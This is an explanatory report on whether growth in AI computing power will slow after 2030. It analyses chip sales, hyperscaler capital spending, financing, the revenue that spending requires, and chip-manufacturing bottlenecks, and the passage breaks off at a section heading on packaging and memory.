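# Will the growth of AI computing power slow after 2030? The 2023–2026 chip buildout, its limits, and what they mean for AI forecasts

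## What has been growing, and why the growth may not last

Companies train and run large AI models on specialised chips, which they install by the hundred thousand in data centres. The research organisation Epoch AI reports in its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) that training with more computing power has consistently led to better models. Forecasts of AI therefore often start from a forecast of computing power. From 2023 to 2026, computing power multiplied every year, mostly because companies spent more and more on chips. The world economy grows by a few per cent a year, and no kind of spending can outgrow it by such a margin for long. The growth of computing power therefore has to slow at some point, unless AI changes the economy first. It is not yet known how soon or how sharply it will slow, or how much that will matter for AI.

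### Chips, stocks and training runs

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. Each addition or multiplication counts as one floating-point operation, or FLOP. In the industry, "compute" can mean either computing power, measured in FLOP per second, or the total amount of computing work, measured in FLOP.

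The compute stock is the total computing power of all AI accelerators in use at a given time. Annual additions are the computing power that companies install in one year. Both are speeds. Training compute is a distance, the total FLOP that a developer uses to train one model:

training compute = number of chips × FLOP per second from each chip × seconds of training

AI chips vary widely in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, converts chip counts into equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip most widely used in 2023 and 2024. A Google TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses peak speeds from specification sheets, and real performance can differ.

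Training compute can grow much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, because a developer can take a larger share of the chips or run the same chips for longer. There has been plenty of room to do both. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Labs also use only part of their chips to train finished models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found, based on media reports, that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

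### Growth from 2023 to 2026

In the newest estimate, dated 29 October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You write in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, the rate was roughly 6×. There are signs of further slowing since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant. It suggests that they may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had booked no sales of its next generation, Rubin, up to July 2026.

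Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from January 2026, was higher, at 3.3× a year with a 90% interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. It was fitted to quarterly sales from 2022 onwards, so it includes the rush of 2023. Much of the drop from 3.3× to 2.5× probably comes from the newer estimate's later starting date, so the drop does not show that growth slowed during 2026.

Chip companies had sold a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, though not all were running. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were in use if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. The total sold tripled during 2025, while sales that year were only 2.7 times those of 2024. The total grew faster than annual sales because of the 2023 rush, an effect that fades. Tripling to 20 million required sales of about 13.3 million in 2025. If annual sales then grow by 2.5×, another 33 million will be sold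 in 2026, bringing the total to 53 million, a little under 2.7 times the 2025 figure. Growth in the total would thus slow from 3× to 2.7× even if the chip market kept to its trend. The latest published figure for annual growth in computing capacity, which Epoch AI gave in November 2026, is 2.6×.

All of these numbers rest on estimates of chip sales, because manufacturers rarely disclose their sales figures. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's database span a factor of about two, and the database does not subtract retired chips. Such errors distort growth rates less than levels, provided they stay about the same from year to year.

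Training compute has grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown 5× a year for frontier language models since 2020, or about 10,000× in total. That rate is less certain for recent models, because there is little data on closed models after early 2025. In a podcast recorded that year, Epoch AI's director, Sevilla, and its head of data, Edelman, already disagreed about whether 5× was still the current rate. Edelman thought it probably was not. The record for the largest single data centre has grown more slowly. According to Epoch AI, it has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3× a year.

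### Money times price-performance

The computing power that companies buy in a year is the money they spend times the computing power they get per dollar. Growth rates, written as factors, multiply in the same way:

growth in compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Price-performance should be measured per dollar of total system cost, including servers, buildings and power equipment, but the best data cover only the chips. Epoch AI finds that from 2023 to 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. If the rest of the data centre gets cheaper more slowly than the chips do, price-performance for whole systems improves more slowly too.

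The same data can be used to separate the growth due to higher spending from the growth due to better price-performance. Quarterly chip spending adds up to about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant dollars. From 2023 to 2024, spending tripled while price-performance rose by 23%, and 3.1 × 1.23 gives growth of 3.8×. From 2024 to 2025, spending rose by only 63%, but price-performance rose by 91% as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market, and 1.63 × 1.91 gives 3.1×. (The 2.7× quoted above for 2025 uses a different measure of chip performance.) Most of the growth therefore came from higher spending in the first year and from a new chip generation in the second.

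A jump of 91% is far above the trend. If growth in price-performance returns to 49% a year, additions can keep growing 2.5× a year only if spending grows by 68% a year. The hyperscalers, the few companies with the largest cloud data centres, have been raising their capital expenditure at close to that rate, by 70% a year. If price-performance grows by 30% a year, a more cautious figure that Epoch AI has also used, spending would have to grow by 92% a year.

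If AI capital expenditure starts at 1% of world product, roughly the level expected for 2026, and grows by 70% a year while the world economy grows by 5%, its share will reach 11% after five years. After ten years it would be 124%, which is impossible. A share that starts at 1% can double at most six times, because a seventh doubling would take it past 100%.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that investment in computing hardware grew about 2.5× a year over the past decade, which multiplies spending by roughly 9,500 over ten years. Spending could grow that much because AI started as a tiny share of the economy, but it cannot do so again starting from 1% of the economy.

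Unlike a share, which cannot exceed 100%, price-performance has no arithmetic ceiling, though physics and manufacturing may well limit it at some point. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it has grown about 1.5× a year over six decades. If that rate held and spending stayed flat, annual additions to computing power would grow 58-fold in ten years. If they grew 2.5× a year, the increase would be 9,500-fold. Most of the disagreement about long-run compute is about where growth will fall between those two figures.

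Only a larger economy would raise the ceiling on spending. If AI makes output grow much faster, a fixed share of output buys far more chips. Epoch AI estimates that if the leading labs have absorbed most of the world's compute and still want to grow their own 4× a year, capital expenditure would have to more than double annually from about $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI begins to accelerate economic growth dramatically. This makes the forecast partly circular, because the growth of compute depends on how capable AI becomes, which in turn depends on compute.

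### Three meanings of "slowing"

People who say the buildout will slow may mean that growth slows, that annual additions stop rising, or that the stock shrinks, which are very different claims. The table is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts from the stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and the 13.3 million added that year, and it ignores retirements.

| Annual additions after 2025 | Stock at end of 2026 (millions) | End of 2028 | End of 2030 | Growth of the stock in 2030 |
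|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 2.5× a year | 53 | 345 | 2,170 | 2.5× |
| Grow 1.5× a year | 40 | 115 | 284 | 1.6× |
| Stay at 13.3 million | 33 | 60 | 87 | 1.2× |

The middle row shows slower growth, which is roughly what flat spending would buy if chips keep improving at their recent rate. The stock still grows fourteenfold in five years. Spending would have to fall by about a third every year for additions to stop rising, as in the bottom row. Even then, the stock more than quadruples by 2030.

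It would be even harder for the total stock of chips to shrink. Suppose chips last five years, though their actual lifespan is disputed. If purchases have grown steadily at 2.5× a year, the chips retiring now were bought when annual purchases were about a hundredth of their current level. Purchases would therefore have to fall by about 99% before the stock began to shrink. The case for a slowdown after 2030 requires only that growth be slower.

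### Gains that come only once

We can expect growth to slow, rather than suddenly stop at a ceiling, because some of it comes from one-off gains that run out. Many of these gains come from AI taking a larger share of some total. If AI's share starts at a tenth, the increase can contribute at most a factor of ten, however quickly or slowly it happens. Once the share stops rising, AI can grow only as fast as the total.

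The largest example is the rising share of national income spent on AI. If AI spending rose from 1% to 5% of world output over five years, that alone would contribute a factor of 1.38 to growth in each of those years. In the sixth year, with the share steady at 5%, the factor would be 1. Growth would drop even if nothing had gone wrong and companies were spending more than ever.

Chip factories allow a similar move, because the production lines that make advanced accelerators can also make processors for phones and laptops. If, for illustration, AI's share of this capacity rose from 20% to 80%, AI chip output would quadruple without any new factories. After that, making more chips would require more factories, which take years to build.

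Longer training runs are another one-off gain, but they raise training compute without adding to the stock of computing power. Runs have been lengthening by about 1.4× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, and on that trend they would last a full year by around 2029 (90% interval 2026 to 2036). Anything longer seems unlikely under current conditions. Edelman expects runs to stop lengthening sooner, at three to six months. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer who waits can do the same training faster, and a long run also delays the work of turning a model into a product. Once runs stop lengthening, Sevilla and Edelman expect training compute to grow by 2.5× to 3× a year instead of 5×. These figures do not quite fit together, because 5 divided by 1.4 is about 3.6. Either way, training compute would grow considerably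 more slowly, even with no fall in chip production.

The leading labs have also had a temporary source of growth in their rising share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew roughly 4× a year, from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. Epoch AI calculates that if the top two labs hold 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total, they will hold about 80% within five years. After that, they can't grow much faster than the industry as a whole.

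When several such gains happen at once, they multiply, and growth is front-loaded, or concentrated in the early years. A trend line fitted to 2023–2026 includes these one-off gains in its slope, so extrapolating it means assuming they will continue indefinitely. But the gains need not all end together, and one may begin as another runs out, so the slowdown could be gradual and hard to date. Epoch AI thinks present trends look set to continue through 2030.

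A forecaster therefore has to know how much of the recent growth can be repeated. The questions come in a fixed order, because each answer feeds the next:

1. How much further can spending on AI rise, given what companies earn and what economies produce?
2. How many accelerators can the factories make, and how fast will price-performance improve?
3. How much electricity and how many sites can the builders of data centres get, and how soon?
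4. If the tightest of these limits governs each year, what path do annual additions and the compute stock follow to 2040?
5. How much does slower growth in compute slow the growth of AI capability, when algorithms are improving too?
6. What happens to models of a rapid AI takeoff when their steady hardware growth gives way to a slowing path?
7. How likely is it, after all this, that transformative AI arrives by about 2030, and how likely that it arrives much later?

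## Judging how far spending can still rise

Companies can spend on data centres only what they earn, borrow or raise by selling shares, and their lenders and shareholders expect revenue in return. A forecaster can judge how long spending could keep rising by nearly 70% a year, the pace that 2.5× growth in annual additions requires, by comparing planned spending with national income, the companies' own cash, and the revenue AI would have to generate.

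### The record and the forecasts

Companies publish their capital expenditure every quarter, so these figures are much more reliable than estimates of chip sales. According to Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That was also 84% of their spending in all of 2024, which implies about $250 billion for that year. J.P. Morgan Asset Management puts hyperscaler spending in 2025 at over $400 billion, and the four companies' own guidance for 2026 totals $720–740 billion. A rougher estimate for 2023 is about $135 billion, based on the bank's finding that spending had tripled since then, as reported in Duprey (2025), *JPMorgan Says This Is Where You Should Be Investing in AI*.

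Not all of this spending is for AI. Of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, only $51 billion went to AWS, its cloud business.

Forecasts are hard to compare because each forecaster adds up different companies. The research firm TrendForce includes Oracle and four Chinese companies, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. JPMorgan's strategists count all AI-related capital spending, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* (2026), which also gives a forecast by Goldman Sachs. Morgan Stanley's July 2026 series covers Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and SpaceX, according to 莊's Taiwanese report *大摩看好AI軍備競賽！五大雲端巨頭2028年資本支出衝1.4兆美元、「這家公司」仍是首選*. Its September series gives growth rates for hyperscalers and "neoclouds" (smaller firms that rent out AI chips), according to ANI's *AI spending growth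 seen slowing sharply by 2028, marking shift towards software*. The UBS forecast comes from a Reuters article excerpted in Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. The only figure for 2030 is the analysts' consensus in Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*.

The table gives billions of dollars. A tilde marks a figure calculated from a growth rate or a ratio.

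| Source | Companies covered | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and guidance (Fitzgerald; JPMorgan for 2023 and 2025) | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta; "hyperscalers" for 2023 and 2025 | ~135 | ~250 | over 400 | 720–740 | – | – | – |
| TrendForce (Telecompaper) | Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | – | – | ~465 | 957 | over 1,500 | – | – |
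| Morgan Stanley, July (莊) | Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, SpaceX | – | – | – | – | ~1,200 | ~1,400 | – |
| Morgan Stanley, September (ANI) | Hyperscalers and neoclouds | – | – | – | +93% | +61% | +14% | – |
| UBS, July (Read) | Hyperscalers | – | – | ~380 | 673 | ~840 | ~890 | – |
| Goldman Sachs (Bloomberg) | Hyperscalers, AI spending | – | – | – | ~800 | 1,200 | – | – |
| JPMorgan, November (Bloomberg) | All AI-related spending | – | – | – | over 700 | 1,400 | levelling off | 7,000 in total for 2027–2031 |
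| Consensus (Apollo) | Hyperscalers | – | – | – | ~1,000 | – | – | ~2,000 |

The spending totals in different rows are hard to compare. TrendForce's $957 billion for 2026 is higher than the $720–740 billion of the four companies' guidance mainly because it covers five more companies. Apollo's trillion-dollar figure must also cover a wider group than those four. Growth rates within a row are more useful. For 2027 they range from 25% at UBS to nearly 100% at JPMorgan, so the forecasters disagree even about next year.

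Forecasters agree much more about 2028. UBS expects growth of 6% and Morgan Stanley 14%, although *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026) gives Morgan Stanley's figure as 12%. The same report has Capital Economics, a research firm, expecting AI investment to fall by about 10% that year. JPMorgan's strategists expect a quarter in late 2027 or early 2028 when the outlook for the next quarter's spending is basically flat. They also expect the industry to build 151 gigawatts of data centres for $7 trillion between 2027 and 2031. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same as their forecast for 2027, so if the two figures measure the same spending, they leave no room for growth after 2027. Apollo's consensus is less severe, but doubling spending from 2026 to 2030 still takes growth of only 19% a year.

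Growth in computing power will slow somewhat later than growth in spending. Morgan Stanley estimated in May that at least half of the 2026 capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft and Meta pays for capacity that arrives in 2027 or later, according to Bug's *Google, Amazon, Meta i Microsoft mogli bi dodati do 34 GW* (2026). For Google, the share was about 10%. If spending levels off in 2028, the computing power added each year could therefore still rise quickly into 2029.

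### Comparing AI with the telecom and housing booms

Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, compared the buildout with two earlier investment booms, Asianet Newsable reports. Hyperscaler capital expenditure was 0.6% of US GDP in 2023 and 1.4% in 2025, and consensus forecasts put it at 3.1% in 2027 and about 3% until 2029. The rise from 2023 to 2027 would be 2.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for telecom investment in the late 1990s and 2.2 points for housing investment before the financial crisis. AI spending is also rising faster, by about 0.85 points a year, compared with 0.5 points in the fastest phase of the housing boom.

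Housing investment peaked at 6.6% of American GDP in 2005, more than twice the share due to go into AI in 2027. If AI spending reached that peak share in 2030, and GDP grew 5% a year in current dollars, spending would rise from about $1 trillion in 2027 to roughly $2.5 trillion. So even if the AI boom grew as large as the housing bubble, spending would grow by 35% a year, half as fast as it has recently.

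US GDP is an imperfect basis for comparison, because these companies build and sell all over the world. Their spending is a smaller share of world output, which leaves more room for it to rise. But the telecom boom peaked at a smaller share of GDP than forecasters expect for AI in 2027, so a boom can end long before an economy runs out of income to invest.

Spending can also fall. Housing investment fell from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3% at the end of 2008. Slok thinks the main economic risk, if demand for AI disappoints, is a similar fall in AI spending, as fast as its rise.

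### Cash flow, debt and new shares

Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports a Reuters comparison of spending and cash flow at Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. In the first nine months of 2026, their combined operating cash flow, the money they generated after paying running costs, rose 29% to $542.9 billion, while their capital expenditure doubled to $556.9 billion. Capital expenditure had not exceeded operating cash flow at the five companies since 2011.

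A year earlier they had spent about 66% of their operating cash flow. Now they spend 103%. The doubling therefore splits into two factors:

growth in capex = growth in cash flow × growth in the share spent ≈ 1.29 × 1.56 ≈ 2.0

The second factor is larger, but it is a one-off gain. The share can rise further only if the companies raise money from outside. They have already cut share buybacks by 83%, and stopping the rest, along with all dividends, would have freed only about $51 billion over the nine months, less than a tenth of capital expenditure.

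If the five companies' operating cash flow kept growing 29% a year and their spending grew at the same rate, they would spend about $2 trillion in 2030, which happens to match Apollo's consensus. If spending instead grew 70% a year from the annualised 2026 figures, it would exceed cash flow by about $330 billion in 2027, $940 billion in 2028 and over $4 trillion in 2030.

The banks expect a smaller gap in 2027 because they expect slower growth. Bank of America expects capital expenditure of up to $1,163 billion and a shortfall of about $163 billion (LaC News24, *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, 2026). In June 2026, JPMorgan forecast spending of over $1.1 trillion and operating cash flow of over $900 billion (Fortune, 2026). *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) quotes an analyst who puts the gap for the four largest companies at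 $600 billion through 2028. The analyst's spending total of $1.8 trillion looks too low, though, because this year's guidance plus $1 trillion in 2027 would nearly reach it.

Lenders can cover a gap of $200 billion. JPMorgan expects AI-focused companies to issue $450 billion of high-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026. Another $65 billion would come from riskier loans and bonds, and $25–35 billion from securitised debt, which repackages loans for sale to investors. The total, about $545 billion, is nearly 40% of the $1.4 trillion that the bank expects the industry to spend. Bloomberg reports that debt markets are approaching the limit of what they can absorb at that scale. JPMorgan expects high-grade borrowing to rise by 22% in a year when spending nearly doubles. Mint's *AI's trillion-dollar infrastructure bet* (2026) reports that the bank also expects AI companies to compete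 for investors' money with governments, which are borrowing more too.

The strategists think the sector will need $2.9 trillion of equity over five years, most of it from the companies' own cash flow. But the companies have also begun to sell new shares. The Straits Times' *Meta eyes record US$95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion* (2026) reports that Meta plans to raise up to $95 billion and that Alphabet enlarged its offerings to $84.75 billion earlier in 2026. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom may buy up to $5 billion of Meta's shares, which has raised worries that chip makers are paying their customers to buy chips. The sum is too small to matter much, at about 5% of what Meta hopes to raise.

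Shareholders have become less patient. Meta's shares fell sharply after its results (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*), and Alphabet's dropped 11% in after-hours trading. The financial strain varies by company. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion of free cash flow in the third quarter, while Amazon's was negative $33.5 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

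None of this makes a sudden stop likely in 2027. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion in future purchases, and Meta to about $825 billion in future spending. Newcomers are also adding to the total. SpaceX, which went public in June, plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, three times as much as in 2026. But newcomers have to find the money too, and contracts that keep spending high in 2027 will make a later cash shortage harder to manage.

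### How much revenue AI has to earn

Depreciation spreads the price of an asset over the years of its use. According to the Alphabet statement that Fitzgerald quotes, about 65% of the company's recent infrastructure spending went on servers and network equipment, which generally last six years. The other 35% went on data centres, with lives of seven to forty years. If the data centres last twenty years on average, $1 trillion of capital expenditure costs $126 billion a year in depreciation:

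650 ÷ 6 + 350 ÷ 20 ≈ 126

Revenue has to cover this, pay for electricity, staff and other running costs, and leave a profit. Suppose running costs take 30% of revenue and the owner wants an operating margin of 30%. For comparison, Google Cloud's margin was 36% in the third quarter of 2026, on the figures in Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). That leaves 40% of revenue for depreciation:

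revenue needed = depreciation ÷ 0.40 = 126 ÷ 0.40 ≈ $315 billion a year

Each trillion dollars of spending thus has to bring in about $315 billion of revenue a year for as long as the servers last, and each new year of spending adds to the total required. The next table applies the same assumptions to three spending paths that start from $1 trillion in 2026, after $250 billion in 2024 and $450 billion in 2025. It includes half a year's depreciation in the year of purchase.

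| Capex after 2026 | Capex in 2030 | Depreciation in 2030 | Revenue needed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | $1.0 trillion | $0.64 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| Grows 19% a year (consensus) | $2.0 trillion | $0.87 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| Grows 70% a year | $8.4 trillion | $1.9 trillion | $4.8 trillion |

Shorter lives make the test harder. If servers last only four years, the consensus path needs $2.7 trillion instead of $2.2 trillion.

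Fast growth makes the test look easier than it is, because most of the depreciation comes later. On the 70% path, the companies would spend $8.4 trillion in 2030 but need only $4.8 trillion of revenue that year to show a healthy profit. Once spending levels off, depreciation keeps rising for years, because each year's new servers replace the much smaller purchases of six years before. Companies whose accounts look healthy in 2027 could therefore have lower profits in 2029, even if their spending has stopped growing.

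If revenue kept growing at its present rate, it would come close to meeting the consensus path. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and AWS's rose 39% to about $46 billion. Their combined revenue is now about $307 billion a year, up 59% from a year earlier. Four more years of growth at that rate would take it to nearly $2 trillion. Amazon's management is more cautious about AWS, which it believes can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and could reach a trillion dollars of revenue in five to ten years.

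The comparison overstates the relevant revenue by counting ordinary cloud services, which need few or no AI chips. But it also leaves out Microsoft's cloud and the extra advertising revenue that AI may bring Google and Meta, which would count towards the revenue needed.

A more serious difficulty is that some of the cloud companies' customers are AI developers who pay partly with investors' money. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). When OpenAI rents servers from a cloud company, the cloud company books the revenue at once, but that revenue will last only if OpenAI's customers eventually pay enough to cover the rent.

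### OpenAI's changing plans

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once spoke of a commitment to spend $1.4 trillion on 30 gigawatts of computing capacity. Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the company was aiming to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030, according to a source who spoke to Reuters. In July the projection rose to about $750 billion, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up*. Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports a figure of $856 billion from a presentation that same month.

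The first of these figures may cover years beyond 2030, so the drop to $600 billion was not necessarily a cut of more than half. The later rise of 43% compares like with like, since both figures are compute plans that OpenAI gave its investors. Alongside that rise, OpenAI lowered its forecast of the cash it would burn to $278 billion, so it evidently expects its own revenue to pay for the increase. In February it forecast revenue of over $280 billion in 2030, which means growth of about 85% a year from 2025.

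Even that would be only about an eighth of the $2.2 trillion that the consensus path requires. The rest would have to come from other developers, advertising and ordinary business customers. OpenAI's plans have changed this much within a few months, and the company is preparing to go public, so the plans are weak evidence of what it will spend in 2030. They do show that it had not started to pull back by the summer of 2026. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, has been less comfortable with the spending than Altman, and Mint reports tension between them over it.

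### Why analysts' mistakes do not settle the matter

Analysts have wrongly predicted slower spending before, and by a wide margin. Barron's compared more than ten years of their forecasts for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle (republished by Mint, 2026). Analysts have raised their estimates for the 2027 financial year by an average of 183% since first making them, compared with a usual revision of 33% over the past decade. Their estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. Banks have also forecast too low. In November 2025 JPMorgan expected 2026 spending to top $500 billion, and by June it had raised its forecast to $650 billion. The four largest companies alone now expect to spend over $700 billion.

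This is a good reason to distrust the low forecasts for 2027 and 2028. UBS's forecast of 25% growth for 2027 already looks doubtful, because Amazon and Alphabet both say they will spend considerably more next year. S&P Global has projected that the hyperscalers will spend over $1.3 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *JPMorgan CEO Sees Hyperscaler Spending Hitting $1 Trillion Next Year* (2026). A better forecast would put the slowdown a year or two later than the banks do.

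It would be a mistake to assume that the $2 trillion consensus for 2030 is too low by the same proportion. A 183% increase would bring spending to $5.7 trillion, or about 15% of US GDP, more than twice the housing peak. Given the cash flow projected above, the companies would have to raise $3.7 trillion from outside in a single year, nearly seven times what JPMorgan expects the whole industry to borrow in 2027. If spending rose steadily to that level, AI would have to earn about $3.8 trillion.

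The analysts underestimated spending in years when companies could raise it much faster than their income by keeping less of their cash. Those companies now spend all of their cash, so underestimating how much of it they will use cannot cause as large an error again.

Some of the upward revisions to spending forecasts reflect higher prices rather than more computing power. When Morgan Stanley raised its forecasts for 2027 and 2028 by 9% and 10% in July, the immediate reason was higher hardware costs, partly due to more expensive memory. It estimated that GPU-related costs had risen by about 20%, and a budget that grows more slowly than prices buys fewer chips.

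Higher spending now also leaves less room for growth later. Spending would match the housing boom if it reached $2.5 trillion in 2030. It could grow 35% a year to that level from $1 trillion in 2027, but only 19% a year from $1.5 trillion. A higher estimate for 2027 with the same ceiling therefore implies a sharper slowdown afterward.

Revenue is the better argument for optimism, because it can raise the limit on spending. If fast-growing sales of AI services increased the five companies' operating cash flow by 50% a year instead of 29%, they could spend about $3.7 trillion in 2030 without borrowing. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor interviewed by Barron's, thinks worries about the spending are probably overblown, because the growth of Anthropic and OpenAI shows that people will pay for AI. That growth supports building today's data centres much more strongly than it supports spending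 several times as much in 2030, which would require revenue to keep growing at these rates from a far larger base.

It therefore seems possible for spending to grow 20–35% a year from 2027 to 2030 if AI revenue keeps rising quickly. Growth of 70% a year seems possible only if AI makes the economy itself grow much faster. Spending could also stay flat or fall, as Capital Economics expects for 2028. If price-performance kept improving by 49% a year, the amount of computing power added each year would grow about 1.8× a year with spending rising at the consensus rate of 19%, and about 1.5× with flat spending.

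## Judging how many chips can be made and how much better they get

How fast AI computing power grows depends not only on how much companies can spend on accelerators, but also on how many chips can be made and how much better each generation is. A handful of specialised suppliers make the chips, and some of them take years to expand.

### From wafer to accelerator

A chip factory, or fab, prints circuits in many layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Each finished wafer yields dozens of pieces called dies. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures other firms' designs, does about 90% of the most advanced chip manufacturing. Labels such as "3 nm" and "5 nm" refer to generations of the manufacturing process, and smaller numbers mean newer generations. In an AI accelerator, the dies sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a base that carries data between them very quickly.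 Assembling these parts is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's method is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate).

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of the wafers at 3–5 nm. Most of these wafers went into other products, such as phones and PCs, so packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

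The table follows the chain and uses Epoch AI's figures for 2025. The expansion plans for TSMC's fabs come from 张's *台积电法说会* (2026). The other expansion plans come from Counterpoint Research's *TSMC strengthening foundry leadership amid strong AI and packaging demand* and Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026). ASML is the Dutch company whose extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest circuits. Its current sales come from Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), and the wait for its machines comes from wallstreet-online's *KI-Boom treibt Chipausrüster ASML an* (2026). Focus Taiwan quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, on how long a fab takes. The other lead times come from *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 interview with Dylan Patel, founder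 of the research firm SemiAnalysis. A tilde marks a calculated figure.

| Stage | Recent output | AI's share | Announced expansion | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers at 3–5 nm | 3.2–3.5 million in 2025 | 12% | More 3 nm production in 2027 and 2028 | 2–3 years to build a fab, then 1–2 to reach mass production |
| EUV machines | 17 sold in the third quarter of 2026 | ~25% of their capacity | 110 a year by 2028, perhaps a dozen more | Over a year from order to delivery |
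| CoWoS packaging | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 | Over 90% | 100,000 a month by the end of 2026 | Shorter than for a fab |
| HBM | $35 billion of sales in 2025 | Over 90% | New memory fabs from late 2027 or 2028 | About 2 years to build a fab |

### Taking wafers from phones

The fastest way to make more accelerators is to switch wafers from phones to AI. Raising AI's share of wafers from 20% to 80% would quadruple output, but this is a one-off gain.

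The 20% is a figure for TSMC as a whole, and it rests on revenue. Romeo Dean and Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, credited Nvidia with about a fifth of TSMC's capacity, judging by what AI customers pay the company. Those payments cover packaging as well as wafers. Epoch AI counted the wafers themselves, and its 12% gives a larger gain:

80 ÷ 12 ≈ 6.7

Spread evenly over four years, the shift would multiply chip output by 1.6 each year. In the fifth year the factor would be 1.

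Chip designers have already used part of this gain in 2026. According to SemiAnalysis estimates in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026), AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output this year and will take 86% in 2027. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD are all moving to that process at once. It brings in 33% of TSMC's wafer revenue, and everything at 7 nm or newer brings in 79%, according to Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026). AI's 3 nm wafers alone would then account for about a quarter of TSMC's advanced production:

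0.60 × 33 ÷ 79 ≈ 0.25

This figure is rough because it measures revenue, includes the older 7 nm process and leaves out AI chips made at 5 nm. But such a jump is plausible, since TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* reports that TSMC expects demand for AI accelerator wafers to grow 11-fold over that period, or about 1.8× a year. If AI now uses a quarter of leading-edge wafers, the remaining gain is 3.2× instead of 6.7×.

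Phones and PCs seem able to give up more capacity, although Patel thinks they have none left to give. SemiAnalysis itself calculates that a quarter of the 3 nm wafers now used for smartphones would make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Still, 80% may be too high a ceiling. Patel says TSMC prefers to allot wafers to ordinary server processors, which it regards as a steadier business, and AI data centres need those processors too.

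TSMC also has nearly 25 construction projects under way, 张 reports, and plans 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next few years. It has added a 3 nm fab in Tainan, due to start mass production in the first half of 2028, and brought forward its second Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027. Capacity for its newest processes, 2 nm and A16, is due to grow 70% a year. But production at 2 nm began only recently, so that rate is a poor guide to growth in advanced capacity overall.

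### Packaging and memory

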